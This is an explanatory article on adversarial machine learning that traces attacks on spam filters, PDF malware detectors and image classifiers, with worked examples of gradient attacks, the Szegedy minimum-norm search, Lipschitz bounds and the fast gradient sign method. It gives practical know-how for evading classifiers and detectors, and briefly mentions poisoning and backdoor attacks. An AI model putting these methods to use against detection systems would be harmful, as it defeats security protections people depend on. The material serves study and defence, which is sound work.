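# Adversarial examples and other integrity attacks on machine-learning models: how they work, why they work and who uses them

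## What an integrity attack is

An integrity attack on a machine-learning model tries to make the model give wrong outputs of the attacker's choosing. It differs from an attempt to shut a system down or extract data from it, because the system keeps running and its owner may notice nothing. The best-known integrity attacks use adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly so that the model misclassifies them. An altered photograph can look the same to a person but get a different label from the model.

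Integrity attacks belong to a branch of computer security called adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts more than 11,000 papers published in the field between 2021 and July 2024. The well-known cases it mentions include stop signs that a vision system classified as speed-limit signs, and people whose glasses led a system to misidentify them. The field's terms "attacker" and "defender" imply that the attacker means harm and the defender deserves protection. These terms fit awkwardly when artists, privacy campaigners and others use the same techniques against systems they regard as harmful, as they have since begun to do.

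### A classifier and its gradient

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a set of classes. For example, a classifier might sort pictures of four grey pixels, arranged in a square, into forward slashes and backslashes. Each pixel has a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A picture shows a forward slash if its top-right and bottom-left pixels are bright, and a backslash if the other two are. The picture (0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2), with its pixels listed from left to right and top to bottom, is plainly a forward slash.

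Suppose a classifier for such pictures multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and subtracts a constant, and that training has set the weights to −4, 4, 2 and −2 and the constant to 3. The picture's score is then −0.8 + 3.2 + 1.6 − 0.4 − 3 = 0.6. A positive score means "forward slash", so the classifier is right, but only by a small margin. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−score), turns 0.6 into a probability of about 65%.

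Training uses a loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct label. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class, which here is about 0.44. The training program calculates how quickly the loss would change with a small change in each weight, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The list of these rates of change is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.

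An attacker can do the same calculation with the weights held fixed, working out how the loss would change if each *pixel* moved a little. This is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and for the slash it is roughly (1.42, −1.42, −0.71, 0.71). The signs show that brightening the top-left and bottom-right pixels raises the loss, and so does darkening the other two. If the attacker moves every pixel by 0.1 in the direction that raises the loss, the picture becomes (0.3, 0.7, 0.7, 0.3). A person would still see a forward slash, but the score has dropped to −0.6 and the classifier outputs "backslash".

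Real image classifiers take in many thousands of pixels and pass them through many layers, so their scores are not simple weighted sums. The gradient with respect to the input is still easy to compute, because the software that computes gradients for training can also compute this one.

The change added to the original input is called the perturbation. Whether it counts as small depends on how its size is measured, and researchers mostly use two measures, called norms. The L2 norm is the perturbation's Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest change to any one pixel. For the perturbation above, (0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 0.1), the L2 norm is √0.04 = 0.2 and the L-infinity norm is 0.1. Brightening only the top-left pixel by 0.2 would also fool the classifier (the score becomes −0.2). That perturbation has the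 same L2 norm, but its L-infinity norm is 0.2. A rule that no pixel may change by more than 0.1 therefore allows only the first attack, while an L2 limit of 0.2 allows both. The usual symbol for the limit is epsilon (ε).

The choice of norm affects what an attack looks like. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field, associates L2 and L-infinity limits with a faint blur over the whole image. A limit on the L1 norm, which is the sum of the sizes of the changes, tends to produce a few strongly altered pixels, like grains of salt and pepper.

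### The vocabulary of attacks

The terms for sorting attacks come from work on spam filters and network intrusion detectors. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, proposed to describe any attack on a learning system by the attacker's influence, the kind of security violation and how specific the aim is. They expanded the scheme four years later (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*) and illustrated it with a spam filter:

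| | Integrity: spam gets through | Availability: the user loses the use of the mail system |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative**: the attacker influences the training data | Before a campaign, the spammer sends harmless messages that contain the campaign's words | The attacker sends spam padded with ordinary words, and the filter begins to block ordinary mail |
| **Exploratory**: the attacker leaves training alone | The spammer disguises the wording of the spam | The attacker floods the victim's inbox |

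In a causative integrity attack, the attacker manipulates the training data so that the model later accepts input it should reject. For example, a simple spam filter looks at which words a message contains and ignores their order, so it can't distinguish the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" from the innocent "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" If the filter trains on enough copies of the innocent message, it will later let the pitch through. Researchers now mostly use "poisoning" for attacks on the training data and "evasion" for attacks that alter the input to a trained model. People have since used poisoning outside spam, by altering their own pictures before publishing them.

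This scheme defined an integrity attack narrowly, as one in which a harmful input passes as harmless (a false negative). Getting harmless inputs blocked, as when a merchant gets a competitor's web traffic classified as an intrusion, counted as an attack on availability. The 2006 version had reserved "availability" for attacks that cause so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes unusable, while the 2010 version tied it mainly to false positives. These definitions suit a classifier that acts as a gatekeeper with two classes. Barreno and colleagues limited their analysis to that case and remarked that more classes would not be straightforward. The definitions fit much less well when a model names objects in photographs. Biggio and Roli describe attacks on the vision system of a humanoid robot that distinguishes 28 kinds of object. In one attack, the system classifies a bottle of laundry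 detergent as a cup, and neither of those classes is the harmful one.

Current usage is wider. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as interfering with a system to "force it to misperform against its intended objectives" and produce the predictions the adversary wants, whichever classes are involved. Availability attacks disrupt other people's timely and reliable access to the system. Privacy attacks extract restricted information, such as the training data or the model's parameters. The 2006 Berkeley scheme left out privacy, as *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) noted when it added the category. Three of that paper's authors had helped design the original scheme. For generative models, the NIST taxonomy adds a category, misuse, for attacks that get around a developer's restrictions on harmful uses.

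An integrity attack can use evasion or poisoning, and some attacks need both. In a backdoor attack, for example, the attacker plants a pattern in some of the training data and later adds the same pattern to an input, which the model then misclassifies.

The word "targeted" has two meanings in the literature. In the Berkeley papers, a targeted attack is aimed at a particular input, such as one spam message, and its opposite is "indiscriminate". In work on image classifiers, a targeted attack usually aims for a particular wrong answer, such as classifying the detergent as a cup, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. Biggio and Roli kept the older sense and coined "error-specific" and "error-generic" for the newer one. Their terms are clearer, but the newer sense of "targeted" became standard.

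Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most send inputs and observe the outputs. A gray-box attacker falls in between and may, for example, know the model's design but not its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical and justify studying white-box attacks as a test against the worst case. Biggio and Roli caution that even a black-box attacker knows something about the model. Someone attacking an image classifier, for example, knows that its inputs are pixels and can usually guess what sort of pictures it learned from.

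### Spam filters, malware and the first gradient attacks

Spammers were evading classifiers before researchers had a theory of it. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated the contest as a game between a filter and an adversary who is penalized for each change to a message. Besides criminals, its list of real adversaries included merchants who kept redesigning their websites to hinder price-comparison programs, and people who shared files while media companies tried to detect them.

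The filter in their experiments was naive Bayes, which scores a message by adding up the evidence that each word gives for or against spam. The adversary looks for the changes that bring the total below the threshold with the least effort. On a collection from a linguistics mailing list, the filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages without any tampering. Once the adversary could add up to 20 words to each message, it missed all 481. A filter built to anticipate this adversary missed only 93 and blocked no legitimate mail, but in that test each side knew the other's incentives and methods, and the filter faced exactly the attack it was designed for. When the researchers let the two sides take turns over many rounds, their strategies never settled. Words that the adversary had overused stopped helping spam get past the filter, fell out of use and then became useful again.

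Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that no real spammer has perfect knowledge of the filter. Their attacker has only a test account protected by the filter, and learns by sending messages and seeing which ones arrive. Starting from one blocked message and one accepted message, the attacker changes one into the other a word at a time until the filter's decision changes, which reveals a word that affects the decision. Further queries then reduce the number of changes needed. Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages and attacked each with three different word lists. The median number of word changes needed to evade the filter was between 10 and 34, depending on the filter and the list, and more than half of the successful attacks were within 17% of the lowest possible number. The attack required many queries, with medians from about 9,000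 to 261,000. It also failed to get started in 16% of the runs against one filter and 28% against the other. Still, it showed that an attacker could succeed without inside knowledge of the model.

The filters in both studies were linear, meaning that their scores were weighted sums, like the score of the four-pixel picture. The gradient of such a score is the same for every input, so the attacker can start with the words with the greatest weight. Some researchers hoped that nonlinear models would be safer. Biggio and Roli recall that in 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tried to evade a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, succeeded with only 0.025% of the files and attributed the low success rate to the detector's nonlinearity.

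Both men also co-wrote the paper that overturned the idea. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) attacked nonlinear models by following the gradient. Let g(x) be the classifier's score for an input x, positive for "malicious" and negative for "legitimate". The attacker starts from a malicious input x⁰ and looks for the x within a maximum distance of x⁰ that makes g(x) as low as possible. Each step moves x a little in the direction that lowers g fastest, then brings it back within the limit if it has gone too far, and the steps repeat until g stops falling. Crossing the boundary is enough to fool the classifier, but Biggio and colleagues aimed for a confident error because a defender could defeat a marginal one by shifting the threshold slightly.

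The first test used handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. The attack altered a "3" until the classifier labelled it "7", although it only weakly resembled a 7. The more serious test used PDF files, which were classified by counting keywords. Removing content can break a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords. Five to ten additions were enough to evade a linear classifier almost every time. Evading a nonlinear support vector machine, a type of classifier then in wide use, took somewhat more.

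Neural networks at first seemed much more robust because their score was nearly flat in many places, which left the search no slope to follow. Adding a term that drew the search toward known legitimate files solved this problem, and the networks failed too. The attack also worked almost as well when the attacker had no access to the target's parameters and instead used a surrogate model trained on 100 files that the target had labelled.

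### Who discovered adversarial examples?

Many accounts date the field from a paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues that circulated from 2013 and appeared at a conference in 2014. *Wild Patterns* disputes that date and traces the field to the spam papers of 2004 and 2005. Biggio and Roli argue that deep learning researchers independently rediscovered much that the security community already knew, including the use of surrogate models to attack a target the attacker can't access and attacks that take repeated gradient steps within a limit.

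Biggio and Roli have a stake in this dispute because both co-wrote the 2013 evasion paper, but the papers support most of the claim. Evasion was an established topic with a theory, a taxonomy and experiments. The 2013 paper presents a gradient attack on nonlinear models, including small neural networks, and shows that attacks made on a surrogate carry over to the target. *Wild Patterns* overstates one detail when it credits the 2013 paper with the first adversarial examples on handwritten digits against *nonlinear* algorithms. The digit experiment in that paper attacked a linear classifier, and nonlinear models appear only in the PDF tests.

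None of the earlier work showed the result that made the subject famous, that a deep network trained to recognise objects in photographs would fail after a change too small for a person to see. People in security had little reason to look for this, because a spammer does not care whether the added words are visible as long as the message arrives and still sells the product. Biggio and Roli consider it a misconception that adversarial examples must use the smallest possible change. To judge a system's security, they prefer to increase the perturbation step by step and record how quickly accuracy falls.

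They also accept that the two groups made their discoveries in parallel and from different starting points. Szegedy and colleagues were studying what deep networks had learned, rather than attackers. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label while keeping pixel values within their valid range. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group expected the search to change the background or the shape of the object noticeably, but the changes it found were almost invisible.

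## How Szegedy et al. found adversarial examples

Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, discovered adversarial examples in 2011, but the result went unpublished for almost two years, according to his interview with Scale AI (*Christian Szegedy*). He and his manager had planned a paper called "Blind Spots in Neural Networks", but he didn't get around to it. Wojciech Zaremba then suggested a joint paper on several odd properties of neural networks. Other contributors dropped out, leaving a paper mostly about adversarial examples. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) came out in December 2013. Ian Goodfellow, another co-author, recalls in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) that he coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write it.

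Szegedy et al. also found that in a network's higher layers, random combinations of units (the individual elements of a layer) matched recognisable themes in pictures about as well as single units did, so single units seemed to have no special meaning. In the rest of the paper, they tested an assumption that people working on computer vision seldom stated: if a network labels a picture correctly, it will also correctly label any picture that is almost identical.

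### The search for the smallest change

Let x be a picture with m pixel values between 0 and 1, let f(x) be the label the network gives it, and let l be some other label. Szegedy and colleagues wanted the perturbation r that solves this problem:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

That is, they looked for the picture closest to x, by the L2 norm, that has valid pixel values and that the network labels l. Biggio and colleagues had instead set a maximum distance and looked for the most damaging input within it. Researchers still divide attacks this way. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) calls attacks like Biggio's fixed-budget and attacks like Szegedy's minimum-norm.

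For the four-pixel classifier of the previous section, simple algebra gives the shortest perturbation that changes the label. The score is a weighted sum, so the shortest way to lower it by a given amount is to change each pixel in proportion to its weight. The slash's score of 0.6 reaches zero at r = (0.06, −0.06, −0.03, 0.03), which has an L2 norm of about 0.095. Going slightly further in that direction changes the label to "backslash", and no perturbation shorter than r can do so. The earlier perturbation of 0.1 per pixel was more than twice as long.

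A deep network has no such shortcut. The label f(x + r) jumps from one class to another and stays constant between jumps, so a search has no slope to follow. The pictures that the network labels l can also form a very irregular region, and a search may settle on one part of its edge when another part is closer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that even deciding with certainty whether *any* harmful change exists within a given distance is NP-hard. This means that no known method is both exact and fast for every network. Finding the smallest change is at least as hard, because it would also answer that question.

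Szegedy and colleagues therefore approximated. They replaced the condition on the label with a penalty, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, restate as follows:

minimise c·‖r‖₂² + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The original formula does not square the distance. The loss here measures error against l instead of the correct label, and it changes smoothly, so the search can follow its slope. The constant c sets the weight of the distance relative to the loss.

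For each c, the researchers minimised this sum with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm. L-BFGS compares the current slope with the last few to estimate how the surface curves, so it can take longer and better-aimed steps than plain gradient descent, which uses only the current slope. The "box-constrained" version they used keeps each pixel between 0 and 1 throughout.

A second search, over c, wraps around the first. In the four-pixel case, c = 50 makes distance so expensive that the best r is only 0.04 long, and the classifier still outputs "forward slash". With c = 5 the label flips, but r is 0.21 long. The search tries values in between, narrowing the range each time, and closes in on c ≈ 16.7, where r has the minimum length of 0.095. The largest c that still flips the label gives the smallest change. (The paper's text asks for the *minimum* c, which would be right if c multiplied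 the loss instead of the distance.)

The method finds the exact answer for a linear classifier because the classifier's loss is convex, meaning that it has no false valleys in which a search could get stuck. The loss of a deep network is not convex, so when the search finds an adversarial example, there may be a closer one that it missed. Carlini and Wagner's attacks found smaller changes than earlier methods in every comparison on undefended networks. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used formal verification to construct examples that were provably the closest possible. Such proofs take a lot of computation, and most researchers still rely on searches. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attack implementations without knowing the true minimum, so for each picture they measured the attacks against the smallest perturbation that any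 of them had found.

### What the search found

Szegedy and colleagues ran their search on three kinds of network. The first was a group of small models for MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The second was AlexNet, a large network that sorted photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. The third was QuocNet, which had about a billion parameters and had learned from some 10 million unlabeled images from YouTube. The researchers added a simple classifier to QuocNet to separate cars from everything else.

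The search succeeded on every sample Szegedy et al. tried. Their paper shows pictures that AlexNet labelled correctly at first but labelled "ostrich" after changes a reader can hardly see. They stress that they chose the pictures at random and did not select the best results afterwards. Over 64 AlexNet examples, the average distortion, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel, was 0.006508. That is less than two levels on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

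For MNIST the paper reports the average minimum distortion that brought each model's accuracy on the training digits down to 0%:

| Model | Error on ordinary test digits | Average minimum distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear classifier, stronger weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear classifier, extreme weight decay | 20% | 0.14 |
| Network with two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
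| Network with two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Classifier on top of an autoencoder | 1.9% | 0.086 |

Weight decay penalizes large weights during training. Extreme weight decay more than doubled the change needed to fool the linear classifier, but the classifier then got one ordinary digit in five wrong. The networks with two hidden layers made far fewer ordinary mistakes than any linear classifier, yet it took about the same size of change to fool them as to fool the linear classifier with the weakest decay. A model's accuracy on a normal test set was evidently a poor guide to how close its nearest adversarial examples lay. Many of the examples also fooled networks with other designs or other training data, and early trials suggested that training on adversarial examples might help.

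A later replication found similar but somewhat larger distortions. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) reports a mean distortion of 0.089 over 900 examples for the design with two layers of 200 units, and 0.0107 over 112 examples for VGG16, another ImageNet network. In both studies, photographs needed much less change per pixel than digits did.

To test whether any disturbance as large as an adversarial one would confuse a network, Szegedy and colleagues added random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits. Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so this noise makes the digits barely readable to a person. The classifier still got 51% of them right, compared with about 10% for guessing. Adversarial changes with a distortion of only 0.063, about a sixteenth as large, reduced the accuracy of the network with two layers of 200 units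 to 0%.

The adversarial change is more effective than the much larger noise because of its direction. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so the noise has an L2 norm of about √784 = 28. But the noise is spread evenly over 784 independent directions and typically moves the picture by only about 1 along any one of them. The adversarial change has a norm of only 0.063 × 28 ≈ 1.8, but all of it lies in a direction that the search picked for its effect. Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a similar effect with AlexNet. They calculated the direction in which the network's output changed fastest and moved each picture along it until the label changed, which took a change of roughly 1% of the picture's own norm. This direction fooled the network more effectively than most of the 1,000 random directions they tried for each picture.

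### How much can a network magnify a change?

Szegedy and colleagues also looked for the source of the instability in the network's weights. A typical layer of AlexNet multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants and replaces any negative results with zero. Take two inputs that differ by a vector r. The constants cancel out in the difference. Multiplication by the matrix can lengthen r by at most a certain factor, the matrix's largest singular value. Replacing negative numbers with zero can never push the two results further apart. So the largest singular value limits how much the whole layer can magnify a difference. If one layer magnifies differences at most 2.75 times and the next at most 10 times, the pair can magnify them at most 27.5 times. For a network φ with K layers, then,

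‖φ(x + r) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L‖r‖, where L = L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K

Any L for which this holds for all inputs is a Lipschitz bound, and the smallest such L is the network's Lipschitz constant. Scaman and Virmaux wrote in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) that they knew of no earlier such bound for a neural network.

The paper lists bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for AlexNet's five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for its three fully connected layers. Their product is 792,792, so this calculation doesn't rule out that a change of length 0.001 in the picture could move the network's output scores by almost 800.

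A small bound would have ruled out adversarial examples close to the original picture. Suppose the correct class leads every other class by 10 in the output scores. The smallest output change that erases this lead lowers the correct score by 5 and raises a rival's by 5, a distance of √50 ≈ 7.1. If L were 1, the picture would also have to change by at least 7.1, so no search could find a closer adversarial example. With L = 792,792, the bound rules out only adversarial examples closer than about 0.000009, which is far less than one brightness level in a single pixel.

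The large bound describes a worst case, in which every layer magnifies the same change as much as it can. That case may never occur, so, as Szegedy and colleagues stressed, the bound does not show that adversarial examples exist. For example, if one layer stretches vectors tenfold horizontally and shrinks them to a tenth vertically, and the next layer does the reverse, the product of the two bounds is 100, yet the pair leaves every vector's length unchanged. Scaman and Virmaux point out that the directions that successive layers stretch most tend not to line up in practice. They trained small networks with two inputs, for which a grid search can estimate the true constant well. For a ten-layer network, the product bound was about 19,248 and the estimate was 17.1.

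Zou, Balan and Singh calculated a theoretical bound of about 2,510 for AlexNet with different weights and scaling. They then measured how strongly the network magnified tiny changes around 500 photographs, and the highest value was 1.44. This sample doesn't prove that the network never magnifies changes more than that, but the measured values were far below the bound. The statistician Cosma Shalizi had made a related objection soon after Szegedy et al.'s paper came out, in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014). He found the Lipschitz constant "not very persuasive" as an explanation because it is a property of the whole function, while adversarial examples depend on what happens near a particular picture.

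*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) says the product bound has remained popular because it is easy to compute, but calls it potentially "overly conservative". Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising each layer's bound during training to keep the product small. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), Newhouse, Hess and colleagues tested a strict version of this idea. They compared two small image classifiers that were both right on about 45% of ordinary pictures, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. The classifier with the smaller bound kept more of its accuracy as the adversarial perturbations grew.

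Limiting the bound reduced accuracy much more for a transformer, the type of network used in language models. With a bound below 10, their transformer reached 21% accuracy on internet text, against 39.4% for an unconstrained model. To match that model, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. Even then, the largest value inside the network on a sample of 393,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) was only 160, so the network was far from the worst case that the bound allows.

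### Pockets

Szegedy and colleagues could not explain their discovery from the weights, and they ended their paper by asking how a network that does well on new pictures can fail on pictures that look identical to the ones it gets right. Doing well on new pictures supposedly means that the network has learned something general about the objects in them.

Szegedy et al. guessed that adversarial examples occupy low-probability "pockets" in the space of possible pictures. They compared these to the rational numbers. There is a rational number arbitrarily close to any real number, but a real number picked at random from an interval has zero probability of being rational. Similarly, adversarial examples might lie close to virtually every test picture and still almost never turn up in a test set. The researchers presented this as a possibility and said they did not know how often adversarial examples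 occur.

The comparison can't be literally true, because every interval of real numbers contains rational numbers, but some neighbourhoods of pictures contain no adversarial examples. A network's scores change continuously with its input, as the Lipschitz bound implies. If the correct class scores strictly highest for some picture, it therefore also scores highest for every picture within some small distance. Shalizi's reading group considered whether a network could be wrong on a dense set of pictures without affecting its average error. Shalizi agreed that it could in principle, but added, "good luck proving that there is a countable dense subset of adversarial dogs."

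A weaker version of the guess avoids this objection. Adversarial regions may have some volume but take up so little of the space around each picture that random changes rarely land in them. This would fit the experiment with Gaussian noise, but it fits the results for linear classifiers much less well. A linear classifier for ten digits divides the space of pictures into at most ten regions with flat sides, so it can't have scattered pockets, yet a distortion of 0.062 was enough to fool one.

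Goodfellow and Szegedy, who had both worked on the original paper, soon abandoned the idea that adversarial examples lie in pockets. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), they and Shlens changed an image of a digit by increasing amounts in a single well-chosen direction and found that the wrong labels persisted over a long continuous stretch. They concluded that "space is not full of pockets of adversarial examples".

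## Goodfellow et al.: the linear explanation and the fast gradient sign method

In December 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples fool deep networks because the networks behave too much like linear models. Researchers had earlier attributed the problem to the networks' extreme nonlinearity, perhaps made worse by overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of its training data. The linear explanation would explain why the linear classifiers in Szegedy and colleagues' experiments had failed too. It also suggested a much faster attack, which needs only one gradient calculation per picture.

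### Small changes that add up

The argument starts from the limited precision of digital images. An image file usually stores each pixel value as one of 256 levels and discards anything finer. If a perturbation η changes every pixel of an image x by less than one level, a classifier should classify x + η the same way as x.

A linear model may do so anyway. If its weights are w, its score for the altered picture is

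w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

so the perturbation shifts the score by w·η. An attacker who may change each input by at most ε gets the largest shift by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative. In symbols, η = ε·sign(w), where sign(w) replaces each weight with +1 or −1. (The paper's text leaves out this ε, but its result needs it.) Each input then contributes ε times the size of its weight. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the total shift is ε·m·n.

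If ε = 0.007 and m = 0.01, the shift is about 0.05 for an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, and about 10.5 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 input values. In both cases, no input value changes by more than 0.007. If a model gives odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the right class, the smaller shift lowers them to about 950 to 1, while the larger one turns them into more than 35 to 1 against.

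Random noise of the same size would typically move the photograph's score by only about 0.03, because most of its contributions cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the adversarial effect to steganography, the practice of hiding messages in pictures. A linear model responds to whatever matches its weights, even if the rest of the picture is much stronger.

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) identified a weakness in this formula. The formula holds m fixed while n grows, but if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the original score w·x also grows in proportion to n, so the shift is no larger relative to the score. Tanay and Griffin tested this by enlarging MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and training a linear classifier on each version to tell 3s from 7s. Fooling the classifier on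 99% of the digits took an L2 perturbation of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Per pixel, that is about 0.16 in both cases, so the classifier was hardly any easier to fool with fifty times as many inputs.

Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Every picture is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise on the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and gives every pixel on the right about the same weight. If that weight is 1, changing each of those pixels by 0.007 shifts the score by 35, but the two classes are 5,000 apart and the boundary lies 2,500 from each. To cross it, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, and a person would then be unsure of the class too.

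Having many inputs is therefore not enough to make a linear model vulnerable. Its weights must also respond to directions that have little to do with the visible difference between the classes. The enlarged digits are a limited test, since enlarging a digit adds little new detail, whereas a sharper photograph may add a lot. Still, the calculation with 784 and 150,528 inputs illustrates how small changes add up, and does not by itself predict that photographs are easier to attack than digits.

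### From linear models to deep networks

Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the linear explanation to apply. Designers choose components that behave linearly because they make networks easier to train. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), for example, passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A maxout unit computes several weighted sums and outputs the largest. Designers also tune networks that use the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, so that it usually operates in its nearly straight middle part.

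If a network is nearly linear around a picture, an attacker can replace its loss with a straight-line approximation. Let J(θ, x, y) be the loss of a model with parameters θ on an input x with correct label y, and let g be the gradient of J with respect to x. For a small perturbation η,

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

The attacker wants to make the right-hand side as large as possible without changing any input by more than ε. Each term involves only one input, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately: +ε where the gradient is positive and −ε where it is negative. The resulting adversarial example is

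x̃ = x + ε·sign(g)

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which was used in the attack on the four-pixel slash. Attackers usually also clip the result to keep every pixel within its valid range. L-BFGS, the method Szegedy and colleagues used, needs many gradient calculations for each value of c it tries. FGSM needs only one, which made it practical to produce adversarial examples continually during training.

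A logistic regression with three inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the weights are (2, −3, 1), with no constant term, and the input x = (0.6, 0.3, 0.5) belongs to the positive class.

- The score is 1.2 − 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.8. This gives the correct class a probability of 69% and a loss of 0.371.
- For logistic regression, the gradient of the loss is the predicted probability minus 1, times the weights. Here that is −0.31 × (2, −3, 1) = (−0.62, 0.93, −0.31), with signs (−, +, −).
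- With ε = 0.2, the adversarial example is (0.4, 0.5, 0.3).
- Its score is 0.8 − 1.5 + 0.3 = −0.4. The probability of the correct class drops to 40%, and the model gives the wrong answer.

The straight-line approximation predicted a loss of 0.743, but the actual loss is 0.913 because the loss curves upward as the score falls. The direction of the change is still the best possible, because the loss depends only on the score, the score is linear, and no other change within the limit lowers the score by more than 1.2. FGSM therefore finds the exact change that most increases the loss for logistic regression, while for a deep network it only estimates that change from the slope at one point.

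Without the sign function, the step would be proportional to the gradient. Scaled so that its largest change is 0.2, it would lower the score by only 0.93, because it would not use the full allowance for the first and third inputs. Readers may see the formula without the sign function, as in the manual for CleverHans, a library of attack software (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018, *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*).

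### What one step did to real models

Goodfellow and colleagues attacked models trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Softmax regression, in the second row, extends logistic regression to more than two classes.

| Model and data | ε | Error on adversarial examples | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST 3s and 7s | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
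| Softmax regression, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The logistic regression misclassified only 1.6% of the unaltered 3s and 7s. An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, so a person can easily see the change. Goodfellow and colleagues defended this value by arguing that MNIST pixels record little more than whether there is ink, and people can still read the altered digits.

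The paper's best-known example uses a much smaller change. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after an FGSM step with ε = 0.007. Goodfellow, in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, adds that the change was too small to alter the 8-bit version of the picture. It affected the network only because the network took 32-bit numbers as input, so saving the altered photograph as an ordinary 8-bit image file would have removed the change.

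The panda is a single example, but FGSM evidently works on many photographs. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites a later ImageNet experiment by Kurakin and colleagues in which FGSM caused error rates of about 63% to 69% for ε between 2 and 32 on the 256-level scale. In a linear model, a perturbation sixteen times as large would shift the score sixteen times as far. The narrow range of error rates suggests that the linear approximation soon becomes inaccurate for these networks as ε grows.

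The models in the first two rows of the table are linear, so their failure shows that linearity can be enough to make a model vulnerable, but it doesn't explain why deep networks fail. Tanay and Griffin add that the perturbations look different in the two cases. The one that fools the logistic regression is a visible smudge resembling an average 3 minus an average 7, while the one added to the panda image looks like fine-grained static.

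The maxout results are better evidence, because the attack relies on a straight-line approximation that would have been useless if the loss curved wildly. Yet FGSM can succeed without the loss being straight, because a step in a direction that initially raises the loss usually leaves it higher even if the loss curves. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* did not measure how straight the loss was between each picture and its adversarial example. Among later tests, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the gradient changed greatly along that path.

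### Testing the rival explanations

Goodfellow and Szegedy had abandoned the "pockets" hypothesis after a test that traced one image of a 4 along the FGSM direction. As ε varied, the ten class scores followed a few nearly straight segments. These segments support the linear account more directly than the persistence of the wrong labels does, since a curved boundary can also enclose a large region. They are weaker evidence at large ε, because a maxout network is piecewise linear by construction and its scores must eventually become straight lines far from the data, however they behave near the image.

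Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, found independent evidence against the idea that adversarial images lie in tiny pockets. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, added random noise to each image 100 times at every noise level, and recorded the new labels. Moving the images completely out of the adversarial region took noise considerably stronger than the perturbation that had created them, whereas a little noise would have been enough if the region were a tiny pocket. The regions around the original images were even more stable.

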